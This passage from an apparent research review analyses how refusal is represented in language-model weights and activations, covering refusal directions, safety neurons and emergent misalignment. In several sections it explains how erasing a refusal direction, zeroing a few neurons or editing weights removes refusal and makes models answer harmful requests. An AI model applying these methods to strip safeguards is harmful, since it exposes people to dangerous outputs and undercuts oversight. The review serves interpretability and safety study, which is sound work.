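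Yu and colleagues also tested whether knowing the circuit helps during fine-tuning. They trained both models on HelpSteer2, a dataset meant to make responses more helpful, and measured the share of harmless responses to AdvBench. With ordinary LoRA, that share fell from 94.5% to 89.8% for Llama and from 100% to 97.6% for Qwen. With their circuit-based method, it was 93.8% for Llama and 99.2% for Qwen, and Llama's mathematics score was a point higher than with LoRA.

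The abstract reports 96.5% "safety retention", the average of those two final figures, for fine-tuning that leaves the circuit out. But the method section describes training only the circuit and freezing the rest of the model. These results therefore can't establish that leaving the circuit alone preserved safety. If only the circuit was trained, the small number of trainable weights might explain the result, and the natural control would be to train a random set of weights of the same size.

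### The prompts behind a weight score

The scores in this section depend on the chosen prompts, although the weights they rate do not. Wanda uses the norms of recorded activations, and ActSVD decomposes a layer's recorded outputs. SNIP's gradient contains the input $h_j$ as a factor, even though the method appears to use only the weights. SafeSeek's switches depend on the examples used to train them.

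Suppose a different batch of refusals gave the two-weight row input norms of $(2, 1)$ instead of $(0.1, 4)$. The safety scores would become $(4, 0.5)$, so the first weight would top both lists and the set difference would be empty. The row would no longer contain a safety-specific weight, even though the model had not changed.

Work on ordinary pruning gives some idea of how much the choice of calibration data matters. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compares models after Wanda has removed 60% of their weights using different calibration texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best and worst texts gave benchmark scores 4.4 points apart. For Qwen2.5-7B, two of the texts gave scores 13.9 points apart. Those figures measure general ability, whereas a search for refusal depends on the calibration data twice, once for each list. Li and colleagues found limited overlap between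 safety regions from different datasets, and the overlap shrank further once they subtracted utility.

A weight's Wanda score is its magnitude multiplied by the norm of its input activations, so a high score on refusals reflects both the weight and its inputs while the model refuses.

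## Finding directions and neurons that carry refusal in activations

Pruning scores use activations to rate weights, but researchers can also compare the activations themselves. They run a model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the residual stream, and look for differences. They may find a direction, meaning one particular combination of all the numbers in the stream, or a set of individual neurons. Most work on directions starts with difference-in-means, which averages the activations for each set of prompts and subtracts one average from the other.

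### Subtracting two averages

Let $h_{\ell,i}(x)$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $i$, when the model reads prompt $x$. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts and a set $\mathcal{B}$ of harmless ones, the difference-in-means vector is

$$r_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} h_{\ell,i}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}} h_{\ell,i}(x).$$

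For example, the subtraction cancels the effect of prompt length if both sets contain a similar mix of long and short prompts. Any feature that differs on average between the sets remains, even if it is unrelated to harm.

Each layer and token position gives its own vector, so the researcher has to choose one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, considered only positions after the user's request. A chat model receives each request inside a fixed template, which ends with a few tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. At those tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. From the vectors at these positions, they chose the one with the strongest effect on refusal in held-out prompts and little effect on other behavior.

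They measured that effect by adding the vector, $h' = h + r$, and by projecting it out, $h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$, where $\hat r = r/\|r\|$. Projecting it out sets the activation's component along the direction, $\hat r^{\top}h$, to zero.

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries. Two harmful prompts give $(3,5)$ and $(5,5)$, and two harmless ones give $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$. The averages are $(4,5)$ and $(1,1)$, so $r = (3,4)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation $(2,1)$ gives $(5,5)$, the same activation that one of the harmful prompts produced, so later layers respond as they would to that prompt. The activation $(5,5)$ has a reading of 7, and projecting out the direction leaves $(5,5) - 7\,(0.6,0.8) = (0.8,-0.6)$. The harmless $(2,1)$ has a reading of 2 and ends up at the same point, so later layers respond to both prompts in the same way.

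Projecting out the direction gives both prompts a reading of zero, whereas the harmless prompts in the example average 1.4. Projection may therefore put the model in a state that rarely occurs otherwise, which is one possible source of side effects.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They computed average activations from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per model. When they removed the chosen direction throughout the network, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and a separate model classified many of the answers as unsafe. When they added the direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the health benefits of yoga, with the reply that yoga can be dangerous.

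The erasure test is good evidence that refusal in these models depends on something along the direction. The addition test supports only the looser kind of sufficiency. The researchers chose each direction for its effect on refusal, so their success cannot show that it is the only direction with that effect.

The paper's own results hint that this direction is not the whole mechanism of refusal. With the default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), erasing the direction had far less effect on Llama-2 models than on Qwen models. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain the difference.

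### From a line to a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They required that adding the direction cause refusal, and that erasing it end refusal while leaving answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Erasing the directions they found lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by about 40% less on average than erasing the difference-in-means direction.

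They then looked for several directions at once. For perpendicular vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ of length 1, a refusal cone is the set

$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\},$$

in which every vector should control refusal. With two vectors it is the quarter-plane between them. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting one of the vectors could work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. Five is not a sharp limit. As they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from the cone had only a weak effect, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

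Perpendicular directions may still belong to a single mechanism. Suppose the stream at layer 10 has a reading of 2 along $r$ and 0 along a perpendicular direction $v$, and layer 11 copies the reading along $r$ into $v$. Erasing $r$ at layer 10 then also removes the reading that layer 11 would have copied into $v$. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models, where erasing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

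They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if erasing either one doesn't change the other's presence at any layer. Several refusal directions passed, and each affected refusal less than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several of them together affected refusal more than erasing the difference-in-means direction alone.

The result is strong evidence that refusal isn't carried by a single direction, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms the model normally uses. Like the learned masks of Yu and colleagues, a vector found by gradient descent shows that an intervention works, but the model may never have relied on it. All the searches also used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated with the difference-in-means direction. They found that text appended to a request can weaken one of the independent directions, so the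 model's inputs can at least affect it. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces with an algorithm that needs much less compute, and left open how they relate to those from other methods.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, beyond their abilities, or addressed to them as if they were human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or abilities.

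Yet adding any of these vectors had much the same effect on how often the models refused. A shared component would explain this. Write two category directions as $r_A = s + a$ and $r_B = s + b$, with $s$, $a$ and $b$ perpendicular and equally long. Their cosine is

$$\frac{r_A^{\top}r_B}{\|r_A\|\,\|r_B\|} = \frac{\|s\|^2}{2\|s\|^2} = 0.5,$$

but adding either one adds all of $s$. If $s$ determines whether the model refuses, $a$ and $b$ can still influence how. The responses fit this account. Directions from the "humanizing" category led models to stress that they are not human, while directions from incomplete requests led to short statements of confusion.

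The similarity in refusal rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main comparison used vectors so strong that the models refused nearly everything, even harmless requests, which left little room for the directions to differ. Erasing directions distinguished the categories better. After Joad and colleagues erased a safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Erasing a direction averaged over all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly, as expected if the categories share a component.

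*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar division between refusing because a request is unsafe and refusing because the model does not know the answer. Adding the direction for either kind of refusal generally made models refuse more, strongly in Llama and less so in Gemma. The choice of direction also changed the reason the model gave for refusing.

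To see what these directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active features,

$$h \approx c + \sum_j z_j\, d_j,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero for any given prompt. They scored each feature by how often it is active on harmful prompts that the model refused, minus how often it is active on harmless prompts that it answered. A feature active on 90% of the former and 10% of the latter scores 0.8.

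The ten highest-scoring features in each category were enough to build a vector that raised refusal, while randomly chosen features had much less effect. A small set of features recurred across all 11 categories. Many others appeared in only one or a few, and some of those matched a particular style, such as the disclaimers that accompany legal advice. The labels may be unreliable, because another language model helped assign them and several shared features looked like harm features on one dataset and like features for missing abilities on another. The analysis is also limited to models and layers with a published SAE.

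### Recognizing harm and declining to answer

Difference-in-means usually compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, so the comparison can't separate harm from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the model's mistakes, in which it answered harmful prompts or refused harmless ones. They compared the activations for these mistakes with those for correctly handled prompts, at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template.

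| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

Activations at the end of a request cluster by whether the request is harmful, and a few tokens later they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

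Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so that test doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction pushed the answer toward "No", even though that answer means the request is harmless. The refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal without changing whether the model judges the request harmful.

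In the comments on the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may be shallower, making the model answer "No" rather than decline, and left open whether models have any general concept of declining.

In later work, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) built the harm and refusal directions by the same method, but found that the refusal reading rose and fell with the harm reading across requests. The two directions can still have a low cosine similarity. For example, moving from activation $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$ raises the readings along both axes, even though the axes are perpendicular. Geometrically separate directions can therefore be hard to tell apart on ordinary prompts, which is why Zhao and colleagues needed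 unusual ones.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the last token of the instruction explained the readings along the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. The direction comes from the activation at that token, so it can pick up how a request ends. Some agreement between similarly trained models remained after correcting for the last token, so the readings were not purely an artifact. *HARC* (2026) nonetheless starts from the premise that the two directions are separate and fine-tunes models to couple them.

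Evidence from other languages fits the idea that recognizing harm and declining are partly separate steps. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Erasing a direction computed from English alone weakened refusal in all of them, and directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai transferred to other languages just as well. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

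Before any intervention, however, three models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of harmful requests in English and 57% to 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts were often less distinct outside English. The refusal direction may be available in every language while the signal that should activate it is weaker in some. Because the prompts were translations of one another, the study can't show whether the direction also covers harms specific to one culture.

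### Reasoning models and the effect of training

An ordinary chat model must commit to refusing or complying in the first words of its answer. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, and each sentence in the chain can change the outcome. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain. In all four models, fixing the chain made the outcome much more predictable, which would not happen if the models settled on refusal before they began to reason.

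For some prompts, the first sentence was enough to determine whether the model complied. In a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, two openings with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 continuations each. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

Refusal directions exist in these models too, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that erasing them worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found in one model that refusal was harder to change through the activations when the chain of thought was held fixed. When the model wrote a new chain during the intervention, that text preserved part of the effect after the intervention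 ended. The text a model has already written therefore helps sustain a refusal, and a search at the end of the prompt would miss this contribution.

Training a model to reason about safety may also change the direction itself. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether each request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In all three models, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training on reasoning.

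That finding is fairly credible because it recurs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training method as well as the paper claims. Plain fine-tuning used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO used a different set of 11,179. The models trained on reasoning also often write a chain of thought before they answer, so their activations at the end of the prompt may differ only because a different kind of text comes next.

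The claims about individual components are less well supported. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. They also trained with a single random seed, so some of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Neurons that change with safety training

A direction combines all the entries of the residual stream. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked instead for individual neurons, which they defined as single intermediate values inside an MLP layer, and compared two models rather than two sets of prompts. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma to follow instructions, then gave each one safety training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which, like ORPO, learns from pairs of responses. They scored the neurons by comparing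 each model before and after safety training, so the scores leave out changes from instruction tuning.

Both models process the same text, which the less safe one wrote. If $a_i(t)$ and $a'_i(t)$ are the values of neuron $i$ at generated token $t$ before and after safety training, its change score over $T$ tokens is

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i(t)-a'_i(t)\big)^2}.$$

A neuron that shifts by 0.1 at every token scores 0.1. One that shifts by 2 at half the tokens and stays the same elsewhere scores about 1.41.

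A large change in a neuron's activation may not affect the output, so Chen and colleagues followed the contrast with a causal test. At each step they ran the safer model on the text so far, copied its values for the selected neurons into the other model, and used that model to generate the next token. Copying the values of about 20,000 neurons (5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) made responses much safer. Copying values for the same number of random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had no effect.

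The paper reports that these neurons recover over 90% of the DPO model's safety. That figure seems to be the safety score after copying divided by the DPO model's score, and by that measure Gemma would already have reached 60% before any copying. As a share of the gap between the two models on the same test, BeaverTails, the recovery was about 102% for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On HarmBench it was between 71% and 82%. These are still large effects for a few percent of the neurons.

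However, the training setup favored such a result. Chen and colleagues used a method that only rescales activations inside MLP layers, which kept each neuron's role comparable between the models. It also meant that safety training could act only through the MLP neurons they were searching. Training all the weights could change attention as well, and this study doesn't show whether so few neurons would suffice in that case.

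When Chen and colleagues repeated the search for training that makes models more helpful, they found many of the same neurons, so the neurons don't neatly separate safety from helpfulness. Their activation patterns were different, however. Giving the shared neurons the values from helpfulness training made the models less safe, and the reverse made them less helpful. A list of neurons is therefore incomplete without the values they need to take.

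### From a reading to a cause

Belinkov's warning about probes also applies to directions and neurons. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal signal of harm remained largely intact after fine-tuning had taught the model to accept harmful instructions.

For this reason, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses a probe only to pick candidates. It then replaces each candidate's value with an average and compares the drop in refusal with the effect of doing the same to 300 control neurons. It repeats the whole search to find backup neurons that take over when others fail.

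Even a successful causal test doesn't identify the weights responsible. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the reading along a direction is also a sum,

$$\hat r^{\top}h_\ell = \hat r^{\top}h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\hat r^{\top}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the stream before the first layer. A reading of 7 could come from contributions of 6 and 1 or of 2 and 5. If fine-tuning lowers it to 3, the total doesn't show which contribution shrank or which weights changed.

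## How weight findings and activation findings translate into each other

A refusal direction is a pattern in the residual stream, and some set of weights must produce it. To find those weights, a researcher can split each layer's contribution to the reading along the direction into smaller parts. An MLP layer computes an activation $n_j$ for each neuron $j$, multiplies it by that neuron's output column $w_j$ (a fixed list of weights), and adds the results to the stream. For a refusal direction $\hat r$ of length 1, the layer therefore contributes

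$$\hat r^{\top}\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j n_j(h)\,\big(w_j^{\top}\hat r\big).$$

A neuron with output column $(0.3, 0.4)$ has a dot product of $0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5$ with the direction $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, so an activation of 2 adds 1.0 to the reading. The activation changes with the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights. A researcher can get the same effect by multiplying either the column or the activation by 1.5.

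Both factors matter when ranking neurons. Here are three made-up ones.

| Neuron | Extra activation on harmful prompts | Dot product of column and direction | Extra contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Neuron B ranks first by activation and last by contribution. It could still matter for refusal, because the sum counts only direct writes, and a later layer may turn what B writes into a contribution along $\hat r$. The same calculation works for attention heads, with an output matrix in place of the column.

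### From a direction to heads and neurons

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used this decomposition on six chat models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in what makes one of them harmful, often a single word. They averaged the residual stream over each of the model's two responses and took the difference between the averages as the refusal direction. Then they projected the output of every attention head and MLP neuron onto that direction while the model was refusing, and kept those with the highest scores. They also looked for "detection heads", which attend more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement.

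One experiment tested whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads by copying only the detection heads' output from the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful one. In five models this closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution between the two prompts, and the reverse swap closed 39% to 71%. In Llama 3 the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%. The refusal heads clearly depend on the detection heads in most of these models, but much of the signal must reach them by other routes.

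Chu and colleagues then edited the weights without any training. They doubled the output matrices of the top 3% of heads on each score and, in some models, multiplied the output columns of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. Against adversarial suffixes newly optimized for the edited models, the average share of safe responses rose from about 43% to about 70%. Since they had chosen most of these weights by projecting onto an activation direction, this is good evidence that such a direction can be used to find weights that affect safety behavior.

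The edit lowered average accuracy on four standard benchmarks by about two points and made five of the six models refuse harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts more often. The paper describes the changes in refusal as marginal, but Mistral's rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, so part of its added safety may come from refusing more in general. Scaling more components could also make a model less safe: in Llama 3, editing the neurons as well as the heads cut safe responses under the strongest attack from 89% to 27%.

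### What an update reads and what it writes

Scaling a neuron's output column changes how much it writes, but fine-tuning can also change which inputs make a layer write. The simplest case is a rank-one weight change, $\Delta W = b\,a^{\top}$, which alters the layer's output by

$$\Delta W\,h = b\,(a^{\top}h).$$

For an input $h$, the update adds $a^{\top}h$ times the vector $b$ to the output. With $a = (1,-1)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, the input $(3,1)$ gives $a^{\top}h = 2$, so the update shifts the output by $2b = (1.2, 1.6)$. The input $(2,2)$ gives $a^{\top}h = 0$, so the update doesn't change the output.

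A researcher who has only the activations can recover the written direction but learns almost nothing about the reading condition. Averaged over a set of prompts with mean input $\bar h$, the shift is $b\,(a^{\top}\bar h)$, which points along $b$ whatever $a$ is. An update with several pieces is harder to recover because the average becomes $\sum_i b_i\,(a_i^{\top}\bar h)$, which blends the written directions and loses any piece whose readings cancel out across the prompts.

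Given the weights from before and after training, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$ can recover both sides. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) did this for the MLP weights. Its main experiments used small transformers trained on an artificial language, in which each request paired an operation with the material to apply it to. The combination determined whether a request was unsafe, just as designing a bicycle is harmless but designing a bomb is not. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe requests with a special null token.

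The safety update's outputs mostly lay in directions outside the old matrix's normal range of outputs. Further training on ordinary instructions had this effect much less. The safety update also responded strongly to unsafe requests and hardly at all to safe ones. Suppose the old matrix only wrote along $(1,0)$, and the update writes along $(0,1)$ when a request is unsafe. Any non-zero second entry in the output must then come from the update, so unsafe requests separate from safe ones in the activations.

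Jain and colleagues found that after safety training, the activations for unsafe requests formed their own cluster. A single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance within it, compared with 12% for safe requests. This suggests how a small weight change could produce the kind of direction that difference-in-means finds. They reported similar clusters, and similar directions written by the weight change, in Llama 2 and Llama 3. But there they compared pretrained models with chat models, so the weight change reflected learning to follow instructions as well as safety training.

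The reading condition also helps explain why some attacks work. When an adversarial prompt succeeded against the small models, the activations resembled those for safe requests, and the safety update barely responded because $a^{\top}h$ was small. The weights were intact, so inspecting them alone would not have revealed the problem.

### When a fixed vector can replace an update

For some behaviors, the text a model is reading hardly affects the direction that a weight update adds to its activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, using a rank-64 LoRA update in a single MLP layer. They recorded what the update added to the layer's output at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.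 Nearly all of these additions lay along the same line, although a rank-64 update can write in 64 directions. Adding that direction as a fixed vector reproduced the trained behavior fairly well, though less reliably than the update itself.

They also trained steering vectors (fixed vectors added to the activations) from scratch. In one task, the model had to work out which mathematical function a codename stood for. An obvious steering vector for this task is the average activation for the real function minus the average for the codename. Steering with that difference worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it, and with one another when trained from different random seeds. Quite different directions can therefore produce the same behavior, so a low cosine similarity between a trained weight vector and an activation direction is weak evidence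 that the two do different things.

Some loss is unavoidable when a fixed vector stands in for an update that depends on its input. In a single layer, the best fixed replacement for $\Delta W\,h$ is its average, $\Delta W\,\bar h$. For a rank-one update the error on a given prompt is

$$b\,a^{\top}(h - \bar h).$$

If $a^{\top}h$ is 2 for every prompt, replacing it with its average in a fixed vector loses nothing. If it is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for an equal number of harmless ones, the fixed vector shifts every activation by 1 along $b$, so harmful prompts get half the intended shift and harmless prompts get one they should not have. Refusal resembles the second case because a useful model refuses only some prompts. Ignoring how $a^{\top}h$ varies between prompts should therefore cause more error for refusal than for a writing style.

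Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) extended this reasoning to a whole network in *First-Order Steering*. They multiply a trained update by a strength $s$, measure how fast the residual stream at some layer changes as $s$ rises from zero, and average that rate over many prompts to get a steering vector. The vector is less accurate if the stream responds non-linearly to $s$ or if the rate differs between prompts, and they prove bounds on both errors. They tested the method in three models on three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and in combination.

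| Method | Responses with the intended style |
|---|---|
| LoRA updates, added together | 78.2% |
| Steering vectors derived from those updates | 42.6% |
| Best of five existing steering methods | 30.3% |

Deriving the vector from the weights clearly helped. However, the gap between the first two rows overstates the loss from using a fixed vector, because the weight updates acted in every layer and the vectors acted in only one. Kunda and colleagues also trained a correction to the combined updates that reduces the error terms, and the vectors derived from the corrected updates reached 46.4%.

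Weight and activation interventions look more alike when they act at the same layer. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight updates, LoRA updates and fixed vectors at one layer in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and all three produced similar curves. Preference for the target concept rose roughly in line with strength and then leveled off, while the ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained fixed vectors matched full fine-tuning on mathematics for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and that LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps.

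An activation method can also restore the reading condition by letting the added vector depend on the activation. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* takes this approach and comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. The two kinds of change still aren't interchangeable. Suppose a block outputs $x + W_2F(x)$, where $x$ is the incoming stream and $F(x)$ the MLP's internal features. Changing $W_2$ affects only the second term, while a linear change to the block's output affects both. Training both kinds of change together improved accuracy by up to 3.8% over either alone, but none of these comparisons involves refusal.

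### One direction, shared heads

Researchers have also compared directions and components in models with emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers to behave badly on unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that separately trained models had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

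Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether models with similar misalignment directions also use the same parts. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the three kinds of bad advice and computed a direction for each. To score an attention head, they copied its output from the fine-tuned model into the original one and measured how far the residual stream moved toward the direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models. In each fine-tuned model, they then replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those from the original model, and compared the effect with that of replacing random heads from the same layers.

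| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for finance and sports and modest for medicine, though the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The test shows that the same few heads account for much of the change in all three models, but not that fine-tuning changed those heads' own weights. A head's output can also change because its input from earlier layers changes, and replacing the output undoes both kinds of change.

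The agreement between directions also has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compares models trained on advice or general chat with models trained on code, and finds low and sometimes negative similarities between their directions. Removing a model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the direction derived from a model trained on insecure code made it more misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment depends heavily on superficial features of the training data, such as response length, and that evidence for a stable internal signature is limited.

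### The same behavior through other weights

A direction can be causally important even when the weights that write it are a poor place to intervene. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processes the same text when told that the speaker is reckless or careful. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the differences before any harmful fine-tuning.

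Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. In a parallel experiment, Nadaf left the activations alone and stopped the weight updates from writing along the same directions. This had no effect on the rate, which was 26.6% with the constraint and 26.7% without it.

The formula for a change in a layer's output suggests why. If $\hat r$ is one of the blocked directions, then $\hat r^{\top}\Delta W = 0$, and

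$$\hat r^{\top}\Delta y = \hat r^{\top}\big(\Delta W\,h + W\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,\Delta h\big) = \hat r^{\top}W\,\Delta h.$$

The weights from before fine-tuning already write along $\hat r$, so fine-tuning only has to change their inputs, which it can do by writing in other directions earlier in the network. Jain and colleagues' small models seem to have learned refusal largely by writing in new directions, while Nadaf's model could apparently become misaligned by using existing ones more.

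The two experiments are harder to compare than those percentages make it seem. The activation experiment trained seven types of weight matrix, while the weight experiment trained only two. Removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked a broader ability to play a bad character. All the results come from one model.

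Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found a similar mismatch for refusal. Because matrix multiplication is linear, removing a direction from a layer's output has the same effect as removing it from the matrix that produces the output. Glass and colleagues used this equivalence to suppress the refusal direction by editing the weights of five chat models. They then trained the models on ordinary instruction data, about 0.1% of which was refusals.

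The edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and the new training raised it to 61%. Yet no training run reversed more than 0.8% of the weight edit. The researchers measured this with the vector $\hat r^{\top}W$, which describes the inputs that make a matrix $W$ write along the refusal direction. The new training added little to this vector, and the addition was nearly perpendicular to the original, with an average cosine of 0.07.

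They conclude that the models worked around the edit. This is plausible, but their measure can't fully establish it because it tracks the size of the reading vector, not the readings it produces. A very short vector can still give a noticeable reading if it lines up closely with the activations for harmful prompts. Either way, someone who checked only whether the edited weights had returned to their old values would have missed that the models were refusing again.

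### Neurons that respond to harm in models that do not refuse

The gap between activations and their effects is clearest in base models, which have had no safety training. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) introduced contrastive neuron attribution in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*. The method applies difference-in-means to each MLP neuron's activation at the last prompt token and keeps the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences. They applied it to eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

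Setting these neurons to zero reduced refusal in all eight chat models, and by more than half in six of them. In Llama-3.1-70B, the refusal rate fell from 86% to 18%. MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of the original on average, so the effect was fairly specific to refusal.

The base models had neurons in similar late layers with comparable differences in activation. Changing those neurons altered what the models wrote about but did not turn refusal on or off. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) also found neurons in base models that already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

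Herring and colleagues conclude that safety training gives an existing structure a new function. Zeroing neurons is a weak test of this in base models, because most of these models rarely refused to begin with. Zeroing lowered the refusal rate from 35% to 21% in Qwen2.5-72B and from 20% to 16% in Qwen2.5-7B, the two base models that refused most. Amplifying the neurons provides better evidence, since it never made a base model refuse but could make chat models' refusals firmer.

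The method ranks neurons by activation alone, so it can select neurons like B in the made-up table. Similarly, the accurate probes in Wei and colleagues' comparison picked out attention heads that mattered little for refusal. In a base model, a neuron may respond to harm while its output column points in a different direction from $\hat r$, or it may write along $\hat r$ before any later layer has learned to turn that signal into a refusal. Comparing $w_j^{\top}\hat r$ for the same neurons before and after safety training would help tell these cases apart. If the dot products barely change, safety training must have acted mainly on the later layers that use the signal.

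## Whether the located regions are stable and specific to safety

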